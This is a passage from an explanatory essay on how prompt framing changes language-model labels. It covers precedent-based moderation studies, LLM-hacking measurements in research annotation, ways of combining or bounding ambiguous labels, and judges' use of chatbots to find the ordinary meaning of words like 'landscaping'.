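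How the facts are described also matters. Suppose the post had ended with "She should hear from all of us". One summary might be that it calls on readers to contact her, which is r2, and another that it expresses hope she will learn how people feel, which is not r2. Under the second summary, Case B forces the moderators to keep the post. Lawyers have to watch for similar slips. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* points out that one trade secrets factor concerns whether someone *could* work out the information by taking a product apart, and another concerns whether the defendant did.

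When a language model identifies the factors, an evaluator can reword the question about each one, reverse it and repeat the prompts, as for any other label. A model biased towards answering "no" may miss factors on both sides. Asking about each factor separately makes framing effects easier to find, though it doesn't remove them. If a rewording changes the final result, the evaluator can see, for example, that the answer about r2 changed, and people can then argue about whether the post urges contact.

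The precedents are also summaries, and whoever summarised Case A may have left out details that did not support removal. Even if the summaries are accurate, a moderator who sees only Case A has a good argument for removal and does not know of a competing analogy. A moderator who sees both may still give more weight to whichever comes first. A search program that looks for similar wording might find Case B only because both posts mention landlords.

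### Applying precedents to language models

A group at the University of Washington adapted case-based reasoning for language models. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested one version with people and another with GPT-4 Turbo. For each new text, a program retrieves the 15 past cases with the closest *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The person or model then marks each case as a precedent or as inapplicable. The most common decision among the precedents becomes the result, and if decisions tie, the closest precedent among them settles it.

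In some of the tests, people and the model decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. In others, they rated toxicity from 1 to 5, trying to match the average rating of either people who had seen toxic content online or people who had also been a target of it. The researchers recruited 35 people through Reddit and 60 through a survey platform. In the comparison condition, people and the model worked from written guidelines instead of past cases. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with cases than with guidelines.

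| Task | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Comments in r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Comments in r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Toxicity, for people who had seen it | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, for people who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These are large gains, but "accurate" here means that a decision matched what the moderators had done or how the group had rated the text. The past cases came from the same source as those decisions and ratings, so they contained information about each community's habits that its guidelines may have lacked. The experiment is good evidence that cases help to reproduce an existing practice, but it can't show that the practice was right or that a comment had only one defensible label. Some of the human results also rest on very few texts, such as the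 ten comments that participants judged from r/Coronavirus.

After reviewing the retrieved cases, the human participants also made their own decisions, which did not have to follow the precedents they had selected. In the four groups where precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. The benefit therefore seems to come more from letting past decisions determine the result than from what people learn by reading them. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines. Chen and Zhang suspect that the community's tolerance of ambiguous comments explains the difference, but they don't have enough data to be sure.

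GPT-4 Turbo assessed each retrieved case in a separate prompt, without the others in context, so their order could not affect which ones it selected. However, the prompt for comments called the past comment "similar" and stated the moderator's decision before asking whether that comment was relevant. Either detail might have influenced the model's answer.

The tie-break is a more obvious weakness. If the model selected only Cases A and B for the post about the landlord's assistant, each outcome would have one vote, and the case with the closer embedding would decide the label. Someone could then reword the post without changing any factor and get a different label. The number of retrieved cases matters too. Chen and Zhang found that accuracy was unpredictable when they simulated using only the one or three closest cases, possibly because a small change could then exclude a relevant precedent.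 Accuracy levelled off at about three cases in one group and five in another, but was still rising at ten in r/Games.

All of this requires a stock of decided cases. Feng, Chen and colleagues propose a way to build one in *Case Repositories* (2023), using legal advice as their example. They collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum. In August 2023, they held six workshops where 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of response would be appropriate, from a refusal to a specific answer, and which features of the question affected their choice. For a question from a company that makes mobile games, the experts mentioned where it operates, whether children play its games and what data its advertisers collect.

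GPT-4 then wrote variations of the question that differ in one of these features. In one variation the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect their own, and in a third they also share it with the company. In the last stage, members of the public rate possible responses and correct faults in the generated cases. This is close to what Rissland and Ashley wanted from hypothetical cases, with a language model writing them. But Feng and colleagues only propose the process and give preliminary examples. They don't test whether such a repository improves a model's answers.

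They also say that cases may make weak precedents if key details are missing or people have no firm view about them. It makes sense to set aside a case with missing details. Setting aside every case that divides people would be a mistake, because a moderator with an open input most needs decisions about those cases.

### Can models compare factors?

In Case Law Grounding, the model labels a past case as relevant or not but doesn't have to list the factors the two cases share. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested this comparison of factors directly by giving six models pairs of trade secrets cases with the factors already identified. Each of three tasks used 253 pairs, with four factors per case.

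The first task was to find every *distinction* between a new case and a precedent. A factor is a distinction if it favoured the precedent's winner and is missing from the new case, or if it counts against that winner and appears only in the new case. A precedent forces its outcome on the new case unless there is at least one distinction. In the harassment example, k2 is the only distinction between Case A and the post about the landlord's assistant. All the models did well on this task.

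The second task was to judge how much one distinction matters, using a hierarchy like CATO's. Suppose a new post publishes a woman's home address but, unlike Case A, does not urge readers to contact her. Both features support the concern that strangers will pursue her, so a moderator who relies on Case A can *downplay* the missing r2. If nothing in the new post supported that concern, a moderator arguing against relying on Case A could *emphasise* the difference. Some connections in the hierarchy are weak, and a weakly connected factor gives no effective support to a concern if an opposing factor is strongly connected to it. The models' accuracy ranged from 65% to 92%.

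In the third task, the models had to list all the *significant* distinctions, those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot downplay. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 34%. One missing or extra factor made the whole list wrong, but this strict scoring probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Two cases with four factors each have at most eight distinctions. A model that judged each correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would still get about half the lists right.

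Zhang and colleagues also found that models used more reasoning tokens on wrong answers than on correct ones. Difficult pairs could lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. All six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

These results matter less in practice than they might seem to, because the comparison doesn't require a language model. The researchers generated the correct answers with an ordinary program that applies the definitions, and people can do the same once they have agreed on the factors and the hierarchy. Finding the factors in a text is harder for a model, and this experiment did not test it.

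### Do cases guide better than principles?

Some developers train models to follow written principles, a method called Constitutional AI. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that principles alone give too little guidance. If a developer tells a model to do what is "good for humanity", the model has to get the meaning of that phrase from its training data, and it is hard to predict how it will apply the phrase to a new situation. Decided cases make the principle more specific, as court decisions show what a statute means in practice.

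Caputo's other argument is based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's observation that people can agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. One moderator might remove Case A to protect privacy and another to prevent intimidation. Both can treat the decision as a precedent without agreeing on which value matters more.

Caputo still wants to use principles alongside cases. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, so a model also needs guidance about which similarities count. In Case Repositories the experts supply that guidance, and Caputo objects that this excludes everyone else's views before the public becomes involved. He proposes instead that the public choose the principles, a model generate cases that apply them, and people judge whether it applied them properly. He also wants the public to be able to correct a model's analogies, much as a legislature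 can overturn a court's decision by passing a law. Caputo offers no test results for these proposals. He wrote most of the essay in 2024, when nobody had yet trained a model this way, and discloses that he later began working with the Washington researchers.

Case Law Grounding supports the claim that cases can guide better than general rules, but the rules it tested were mostly guidelines that communities had published for their members. Better rules might have narrowed the gap, since clearer definitions can help people agree about the same texts. Chen and Zhang did not test rules and cases together, though they expect the two to complement each other.

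Suppose the moderators in the harassment example explain Case A with the rule "Remove posts that urge readers to contact a private person". A later moderator could add an exception for posts that quote someone to criticise them, because the post in Case A did not do that. But an exception for posts about public matters would contradict the earlier decision, because the moderators removed the post in Case A even though it concerned a public matter. People would know from the rule what to expect, and later moderators could change it only in ways consistent with Case A.

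One objection is that precedents can conflict. Suppose a careless moderator keeps Case D, which has r1 and r2 and no factor for keeping. A new post with r1, r2 and k1 then matches Case A exactly, so the moderators must remove it. But it is also at least as good a candidate for keeping as Case D, so they must keep it. *When Precedents Clash* models which court heard each case and the order of the decisions, so that a higher court or a later ruling, for example, can take priority. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, shows that precedents can sensibly constrain later decisions even when some of them contradict each other. Moderators can therefore manage conflicts if they notice them. Case Law Grounding resolves a conflict by counting votes, which hides that an earlier decision may need correcting.

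A more serious objection is that precedents preserve early mistakes. Chen and Zhang's method treats past decisions as a reliable source of truth. Suppose a model labels the first post that has factors r1, r2 and k2 "remove" only because the prompt listed that option first. If the moderators record this label as a precedent, they must also remove every later post with the same factors. Rewording the question will no longer change the result, so the system will look consistent even though the rule came from the order of the options. It is safer to check whether the label stays the same when the wording and option order change before recording it, and to let someone overrule it later. Courts also overrule their own precedents, though this makes their decisions somewhat less predictable.

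Finally, someone needs the authority to decide. Anyone can work out what Cases A and B force, but the post about the landlord's assistant requires a choice between r2 and k2, and that choice will bind people who disagree with it. Moderators may have this authority because their community appointed them. Producing a label doesn't give it to a language model or to the person who wrote the prompt. Written principles have the same problem, since someone must have the authority to write them. But having to keep or remove this post forces a moderator to notice that r2 and k2 are unranked, which the author of a principle can miss.

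## Choosing what to report and do when framing can change the label

A researcher who has a model label ten thousand posts and reports only the total may not notice that no precedent settles some of them, even though a different prompt could have given a different total. A moderator will notice this when deciding whether to keep or remove one such post.

### What it costs to rely on one prompt

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of model and prompt changes a study's conclusion. They use *LLM hacking* to mean any wrong conclusion that results from such choices, deliberate or not. They adapted the term from "p-hacking", which means trying many analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

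Researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families labelled the texts at temperature 0, with five to seven prompts per task. Many prompts came from earlier studies, and 36% were paraphrases the researchers generated.

The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses with these labels. Each hypothesis compared two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A difference is conventionally called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. They counted a hypothesis as a true null if the human labels showed no significant difference.

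In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no difference, at least one tested combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in about 68%.

The 94.4% partly reflects the number of attempts. Eighteen models and five prompts make 90 combinations, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. The figure therefore describes what a determined researcher could achieve by trying everything. An honest researcher who uses one combination should care more about the rate of accidental error, which Baumann and colleagues define as

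$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{false positives} + \text{missed differences} + \text{reversed differences}}{2}$$

The first term is a share of the true nulls and the other two are shares of the real differences, so both kinds of hypothesis count equally. For GPT-4o, the three rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, which gives an error rate of 31%. The smallest models had an error rate of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% from random labels. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

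A false positive rate of 26%, far above 5%, can occur even when most of the labels are right. Suppose two parties each have 1,000 sentences, 400 of them right-wing. A model labels one party's sentences perfectly but also counts 50 of the other party's neutral sentences as right-wing, perhaps because they mention markets. The model is right 97.5% of the time, but the measured right-wing shares are 40% and 45%, a statistically significant difference between parties whose true shares are equal. Errors that fall more heavily on one group can create a false difference like this, and overall accuracy doesn't show how the errors are distributed.

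It is also hard to know beforehand which prompt to trust. A prompt's level of detail and use of examples explained almost none of the variation in errors, yet the best and worst prompts for the same model and task differed on average by more than 10 points on a standard accuracy measure. Subasic and colleagues similarly found that no wording of their judge prompts was consistently best. When they used a judge to rank four models by the correctness of their answers, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third depending on the wording.

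Baumann and colleagues removed the texts that annotators disagreed about, so most of these errors are on texts that probably had one correct label. Including the disputed texts would presumably give a researcher even more freedom to choose a result.

### Declaring the prompts in advance

The same researchers recommend registering the models, prompts and settings before the analysis, then reporting the results from every registered combination. They did not test this, but some of their results suggest how much it might help. When they allowed only the seven strongest models, the share of true nulls with an available false positive fell from 94.4% to 69.7%. When two prompts for the same model also had to agree, it fell to 59.0%.

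In those figures, the researcher can still pick the most convenient model and prompts afterwards. Registering a single combination removes that choice, but it doesn't prevent the model's own errors. A researcher who registered GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt would still get a false positive about 26% of the time.

A researcher could also try many prompts in private and then register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to register the analysis for the next language model before anyone has tried prompts on it. This remedy would be less effective if a prompt that gives a certain result on one model tends to give it on the successor too.

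For open inputs, the registration should also state how the researcher will combine conflicting labels and handle items that stay in doubt. Otherwise, the researcher can register ten prompts and decide afterwards whether six votes out of ten count as a yes.

### Six ways to respond

| Response | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Write a fuller category definition | Can settle many similar inputs at once | May just stipulate an answer |
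| Combine answers over several prompts | Cancels pulls that differ between prompts | Keeps any pull that all the prompts share |
| Report a distribution or range | Keeps the doubt visible | Doesn't give a decision, and may be too wide to be useful |
| Send the item to a person | Someone with authority can decide | Is slow and expensive, and people respond to framing too |
| Ask a clarifying question | Can supply a missing fact or the intended meaning | The person asked may not know |
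| Abstain | Avoids an arbitrary label | Something still happens to the item by default |

Writing a fuller definition is usually the best first step because it may make the other five unnecessary. The rewritten codebook for Cold War documents raised agreement among the three coders who wrote it, and Nakamura and colleagues also tested it with online workers. Ten workers labelled 20 texts with the old codebook, and twelve labelled the same texts with the new one. The workers' disagreement fell from 0.42 to 0.29, on a scale where 0.5 is an even split. Their agreement with the three coders rose only from 60% to 66%, which was not statistically significant. The new rules clearly made the workers more consistent with each other, but it is less certain that they brought the workers closer to what the coders meant.

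Nakamura and colleagues suggest revising the codebook until clearer instructions no longer resolve the disagreements. Any that remain need one of the other responses.

### Combining answers over several prompts

Combining answers works best when the prompts bias the model in different directions. A model that always answers "yes" averages 50% over a flip pair, so its bias towards "yes" cancels out. But it would average 50% for a whale as well as for chess, so that result doesn't settle the label or show that the input is open.

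Averaging over a hundred prompts won't remove an emphasis on physical effort if every prompt mentions it. The average depends on which prompts the evaluator chooses, so the evaluator should balance them as carefully as the two questions in a flip pair.

Subasic and colleagues compared several ways of combining the labels from five wordings. They measured how closely the combined scores followed human scores on three datasets, as a correlation:

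| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score chosen by more than half the prompts | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, with the average where no score has more than half | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The third method gives no score when no answer has more than half the votes, which happened in 41% of cases on tasks with a numerical scale. Although the method looks best, its row in the table therefore seems to cover only the easier items. When the researchers filled the gaps with averages, the result was better than simple averaging on one dataset and slightly worse on the other two. Requiring a majority is useful for finding items that need more attention, but the table is weak evidence that it improves the labels.

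Classifying an item with five prompts takes five model calls instead of one. To reduce that number, Subasic and colleagues trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to predict from the item and the prompt whether the first judgment would match the majority of the five. If it predicts a match, the system keeps the first judgment. Otherwise, it runs the other prompts. They report that this recovers 86% of the decisions made with all five prompts, using about two calls per item.

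The figure of two calls is probably too low for scored tasks. Their calculation has the system stop after one call on 69% of all items, but 69% is the share of *stable* items that the classifier recognises, and on scored tasks only 44% of first judgments matched the majority. With their other figures unchanged, the average is about three calls, which would still be a saving of 40%.

The researchers also didn't compare five wordings with five runs of a single wording, so some of the benefit may come from judging repeatedly. A fair comparison would need a higher temperature, because repeated runs at temperatures near zero mostly give the same answer.

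For an open input, a system should report the vote along with the label. A label of "sport" given under five of five wordings deserves more trust than one given under three of five, and printing only "sport" hides the difference. The vote only counts how the model responded to five particular prompts, though readers may still mistake three out of five for a 60% probability that chess is a sport.

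### Putting bounds on a total

Someone who needs only a total can avoid labelling the open inputs. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts, of which 300 are clearly in a category, 500 are clearly out and 200 are open. If none of the open texts belong in the category, the share is 30%. If all of them do, it is 50%. In general,

$$\frac{N_{\text{in}}}{N} \;\leq\; \text{share in the category} \;\leq\; \frac{N_{\text{in}} + N_{\text{open}}}{N}$$

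Nakamura and colleagues call these *ambiguity-aware bounds*. The width of the range is the share of open texts. It is not a margin of error, and collecting more texts of the same kind won't narrow it.

The alternatives give a single number but change what it measures. Dropping the open texts gives 300 out of 800, or 37.5%, which describes only the clear texts. Counting each open text as half gives 40%. Nakamura and colleagues object that averaging over defensible readings defines a new quantity, which depends on how much weight each reading gets. If all 200 open texts depend on the same question, such as whether exertion is necessary for a sport, neither reading gives 40%, because the share is 30% on one and 50% on the other.

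Checking every text for openness would take too long in a large collection. The researchers therefore use disagreement among models as a rough indicator, which works because models tend to disagree about the texts that divide people. A person then checks a random sample to correct the indicator. If the models flag $F$ texts as open, and the person checks a fraction $\pi$ of all texts, the corrected number is

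$$N_{\text{open}} \approx F + \frac{o - f}{\pi}$$

where $o$ is the number of texts in the sample that the person finds open and $f$ is the number in the sample that the models had flagged. Suppose the models flag 150 of 1,000 texts. A person checks 100 at random, of which the models had flagged 14, and finds that 18 are open. The estimate is then 150 + 4/0.1 = 190. The same correction applies to both ends of the range, so the indicator can be poor without biasing the result, although a poor one makes the estimate less precise.

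The researchers applied the method to 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches to find out which countries present it as a security issue. The three authors read 200 random passages and eventually classified 24 as open. One of the passages called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not mention the Security Council. The original study's definition requires both the language of existential threat and an indication that the matter belongs to the Council, so the passage meets only the first requirement.

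Nakamura and colleagues wanted to estimate how much more often certain countries, such as the five permanent members of the Security Council, use security language. In their regression, labelling a passage as "security" moves the estimate up or down by a known amount. The lower bound counts an open passage, one with more than one defensible label, as "security" only if that lowers the estimate. The upper bound does so only if that raises it. Two standard methods, which assume that each passage has one correct label, gave much more precise estimates. But Nakamura and colleagues found that choosing different defensible labels for the open passages could reverse the sign of a coefficient.

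The bounds can also be too pessimistic because they allow each open text to go either way independently. The following invented example compares speeches by a government and its opposition:

| | Clearly in the category | Open | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government (1,000 speeches) | 300 | 200 | 30% to 50% |
| Opposition (1,000 speeches) | 450 | 100 | 45% to 55% |

According to the bounds, the opposition's share could be anywhere from 5 points lower to 25 points higher than the government's. It would be 5 points lower only if all the open government speeches counted and none of the open opposition speeches did. That can't happen if one disputed rule decides all the open speeches, because then either all of them count or none do. The opposition leads by 5 points if they count and by 15 if they don't. When a few identifiable questions account for most of the open texts, reporting the result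 under each answer is more informative than reporting the widest possible range.

The bounds also depend on the clear texts being labeled correctly. In the full method, the person who checks the sample can correct those labels too. When many texts are open, the bounds may be too wide to be useful, and the researcher then has to improve the codebook or give up on the question.

### Sending items to people

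Human labels protect well against false positives. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels and no model labels produced false positives in about 10% of cases. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised this to 30% or more. But a small sample misses many real differences. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall error rate was about 20%.

Statistical corrections use the human labels to estimate the model's errors and adjust the result. They reduced false positives to about the same level as human labels alone, but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with an uncorrected mixture. They also treat the human label as correct. For an open text, one person's forced choice is no more correct than the opposite label, so the correction would replace the model's arbitrary choice with a person's.

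Whether people should review a random sample or the items a model finds doubtful depends on the purpose. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, selecting texts on which a model stated low confidence gave hardly better final estimates than selecting at random. For finding gaps in a codebook, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reading the texts on which models disagree, since these are more likely to expose an unclear rule. A project can do both if the researcher keeps the random sample separate and uses it for the estimates.

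When an item needs a decision and not just a label for a statistic, the reviewer should see the original text, the competing labels and the best reason for each. If the reviewer sees only the model's recommendation to remove the item, that recommendation frames the reviewer's decision too.

### Asking and abstaining

A clarifying question helps when the person who wants the label knows something the model doesn't. If someone asks whether chess is a sport because they are applying for tax relief in Germany, one question about their purpose gives the model enough information to answer. A question can also establish which meaning of an ambiguous term the person intends. It doesn't help when a category has a vague boundary that the person has never thought about. Asking them how much exertion a sport requires would only pass the arbitrary choice to them, although they may at least have the authority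 to make it.

The wording of a clarifying question can also suggest an answer. "Do you mean sport in the strict sense?" favours a definition that excludes chess, because few people will ask for the loose sense. "Should physical effort be required?" asks about the relevant feature without making either answer sound better. In a batch of ten thousand posts, the system should collect the doubtful ones and ask once which rule to apply, instead of asking about each one.

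Abstaining makes sense if a missing label does little harm. A statistical study can account for unlabeled items in its bounds. In moderation, a post without a label usually stays online, so abstaining has the same effect as "keep". If the system hides posts until someone reviews them, abstaining has the same effect as "remove", at least temporarily. Whoever allows a model to abstain should therefore decide beforehand how the system treats unlabeled items.

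### Can a model tell that an input is open?

Asking for clarification and abstaining both depend on recognising open inputs, since a model that does either at the wrong times is annoying at best. The evidence suggests that it is unwise to rely on simply asking the model whether an input is open.

Subasic and colleagues provide an indirect test. Before choosing DeBERTa, they had a Llama model predict whether the first judgment would match the majority across wordings. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on stable and unstable judgments, was 49%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model recognised only 4% of the stable judgments, so it must have called nearly everything unstable. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the share of stable judgments it recognised to 32%, but lowered its balanced accuracy to 45%. Small classifiers trained for the task reached 84% to 91%.

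The prompts and texts therefore contained the information needed to predict instability, but the Llama model did not use it when asked for a prediction. A newer model might, or the same model might with a better prompt. The test also concerns whether a judge's label is stable, which isn't the same as whether the input is open.

Stated confidence has a similar weakness. Baumann and colleagues asked their models to state their confidence in each label and found that it did not match accuracy very well, though GPT-4o did better than average on most tasks. Because they had removed the contested texts, even a good match would only have shown that confidence is lower when a label is wrong. In the toxicity experiments by Casanova and colleagues, average confidence stayed about the same whether the model had the right definition or a wrong one.

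Telling a model to look for ambiguity can make it find ambiguity in clear questions, as happened in the experiment by Kim, Choi and colleagues. The model might then ask whether someone wants the biological sense of "fish" before it classifies a whale.

A more reliable way to find inputs that fit several categories is to compare labels across wordings and models, then have a person check a random sample. When the labels conflict, the system can ask for clarification or abstain. Comparing labels still misses ambiguous inputs that every model habitually labels the same way. The random sample matters most for these inputs because no disagreement flags them.

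The answer format must also let the model express uncertainty, because a model that would hedge in free text may be unable to when it can only choose between two options.

### Who gets to choose the reading

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *ambiguity collapse* when a model settles on one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones. They object that the reading may be a poor one, and also that when a model gives a single confident answer, the people entitled to make the decision lose the chance to make it, often without noticing that there was a decision to make.

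When the Iowa school district used ChatGPT to look for books depicting "sex acts", someone had to decide whether a brief allusion or a medical description counts as a depiction. Librarians, parents and the school board could have argued about that rule and changed their minds. A list of yes and no answers doesn't contain the rule, so they can only argue about individual books. If many districts use the same model, they may also all get the same interpretation, whereas a hundred librarians would probably have reached several that people could have compared.

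A system often has to choose one reading to be useful. Few people want to answer three questions before learning whether a film is suitable for children, and a moderation team can't debate a million posts. People also often choose one reading of an ambiguous term. A librarian checking the catalogue alone has to interpret "sex acts" and may never write that interpretation down. If the realistic alternative to the model is one hurried employee, the model isn't necessarily worse, and at least anyone can run it again with a different prompt.

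This reply is convincing for small, reversible choices, but it is a better reason for choosing a reading than for hiding it. A model can answer "Yes, if an organised competition of skill counts as a sport" in about the same time as "Yes", and the longer answer gives the user enough information to object. In the school case, the model could apply a reading that the board had approved and list separately the books whose label depends on it. The board would then have to decide perhaps a few dozen cases instead of thousands, and could record its decisions as precedents.

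However, if every answer lists all the conceivable readings, users will stop looking at them and miss the few that matter. A qualification is worth including when another defensible reading would change what happens to someone, such as whether a post is removed or a club gets its grant. If a user only wants to sort a shelf of board games, the model can pick one reading without mentioning the others.

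## Application: asking a model what a legal word covers

A judge's reading of one word can decide whether an insurer pays a claim or how long someone spends in prison. American courts often begin with a word's *ordinary meaning*, what ordinary speakers would take it to mean, unless the text signals a technical sense. The usual justification is that the people who have to follow a rule or contract read it that way. The meaning is usually obvious and undisputed. Lawyers mainly argue about it when each side has a plausible reading, so the cases that reach a judge are disproportionately unclear.

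The standard example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used it in 1958 to contrast a clear case, a car, with doubtful ones such as a bicycle or roller skates. In a well-known variation, an ambulance drives in to reach an injured person. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but whoever wrote the rule was presumably thinking of traffic, not emergencies. A model can therefore answer yes to "Is an ambulance a vehicle?" and no to "Does the rule keep the ambulance out?" without contradicting itself. Asking a model what "vehicle" means might help with the bicycle, but it can't help much with the ambulance, because the doubt there is about the rule rather than the word.

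### A trampoline, a robbery and a dog

The best-known judge to try this is Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in the south-eastern United States. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap around the edge. After a child got hurt on it, the family sued him. His insurance policy covered "landscaping" without defining it, and the insurer refused to defend him.

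In a separate opinion accompanying the Eleventh Circuit's ruling (2024), Newsom writes that dictionaries didn't settle for him what "landscaping" means. A definition that requires it to be natural excludes walkways and outdoor lights, and one that requires it to be decorative excludes regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. Photographs of the trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why. He then had a clerk ask ChatGPT, and later asked Google's Bard the same questions.

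| Question | ChatGPT | Bard |
|---|---|---|
| What is the ordinary meaning of "landscaping"? | Changing the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, for example with plants, paths or fences | Much the same, with patios and retaining walls among the examples |
| Is installing an in-ground trampoline "landscaping"? | Yes, it can count as part of landscaping | Yes under a broad definition, no under one limited to plants |

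Newsom concluded from both models that Snell's work might be landscaping. Bard's second answer is more useful because it identifies the disputed point, which is whether landscaping extends beyond plants. The second question left out the retaining wall and the wooden cap. Bard had just listed retaining walls as landscaping, so mentioning the wall could well have produced a firmer yes.

The models' answers did not affect the outcome, because Alabama law treats an insurance application as part of the policy, and Snell had stated in his application that he did not build recreational or playground equipment. Newsom proposed using models only as one aid alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation, and rejected the idea that a judge should apply a model's definition mechanically. He also came to think that his second question was the wrong one to ask, because models are better at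 describing how people use a word than at applying it to particular facts. He recommended trying several prompts and models, and reporting the prompts along with the range of results.

He followed some of this advice a few months later. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, taken the money and left after about a minute, apparently without touching him. The federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. In *United States v. Deleon*, Rosenbaum (2024) wrote for the court that precedent required the increase, because earlier rulings had applied it whenever a robber left the victim no choice but to comply. In a separate opinion, she added that she would have decided otherwise without those rulings. She concluded from dictionary definitions of "restrain" and "physically" that the restraint must involve the body,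 so fear alone isn't enough.

Newsom had doubts about the precedents too, according to TheLawyerMag's *US 11th Circuit judge explores AI's role in interpreting multi-word legal terms*. Dictionaries often have no entry for a phrase like "physically restrained", so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for its ordinary meaning. The think tank AEI quotes his finding that the answers shared a "common core". The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024) notes that he again described models as a complement to other tools, not a replacement.

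Thirty answers are better evidence than one. But because they all came from the same wording, they show how much the answers vary between runs and models, not how much they would change if a lawyer for either side had written the question.

Judges have also cited ChatGPT on questions of fact. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned, for lack of evidence, the animal cruelty conviction of a woman who left her dog in a parked car on a hot day. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented, arguing that the danger to the dog was common knowledge, and cited ChatGPT's answer that such conditions are harmful. A vet could check that answer, but whether Snell's trampoline was landscaping can't be settled by measurement.

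### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

Newsom's experiments covered two phrases, while *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on 138 short insurance disputes adapted from real policies. Each includes a type of cover, its definition and a description of a loss. In one, a minor accident damages a GPS device inside a car, and the policy covers "car accessories". The prompt ends with the question of whether the policyholder is covered, based only on how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory".

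The researchers tested 15 models from the Llama, GPT, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma families. Fourteen were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, some base and some instruction-tuned, and the other was GPT-4. All are several generations old. The researchers chose models with little training beyond the basic stages because Newsom's main argument is that models learn ordinary usage from the huge amount of text they are trained on. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each possible answer as the next token, without letting the model reason first.

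Six of the 15 models gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 disputes when asked the plainest question, "is he covered—yes or no?" Three of those six gave the same answer in all 138.

They then asked about every dispute in nine forms. For each model and dispute, one answer has a majority across the nine forms. Their counts show how often each form went against that majority:

| Form of the question | Answers against the model's own majority |
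|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is he *not* covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is *not* covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that he is *not* covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 61% |

Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine had the same verdict in all nine forms. Unanimity is a hard test because one of the forms is a double negative that people also find confusing. GPT-4 was unanimous on only five of the 138 disputes, but it gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine forms on 125 of them. About 18% of its answers differed from its majority verdict on the dispute, compared with 32% for all the models together.

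Much of the rest probably comes from the answer format rather than from anything about insurance. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model answered "yes" to the plain question in every dispute, so a judge who asked only that question would see a perfectly consistent model. Across all nine forms of the question, however, its verdicts split five to four on 129 of the disputes. A model that always said "yes" and always picked the same letter would produce exactly that split, because "yes" means "covered" in four forms and "not covered" in three, and the two lettered forms add one verdict to each side. Huang measured the same effect of answer format in moral dilemmas.

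The researchers asked for a verdict on particular facts, whereas Newsom advised asking for a definition. His defenders can object to the study on that ground, but asking for a definition doesn't avoid the problem if the definition is broad enough to decide the case. If landscaping means changing the visible features of land for any practical purpose, then installing a trampoline or building a car park counts as landscaping.

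### Do the models agree with ordinary people?

A model's answers could be stable and still be wrong about how people talk. In a 2020 Supreme Court hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle such questions might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. In an earlier study similar to such a poll, more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States judged the 138 disputes. About 30 people judged each dispute, and they could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide".

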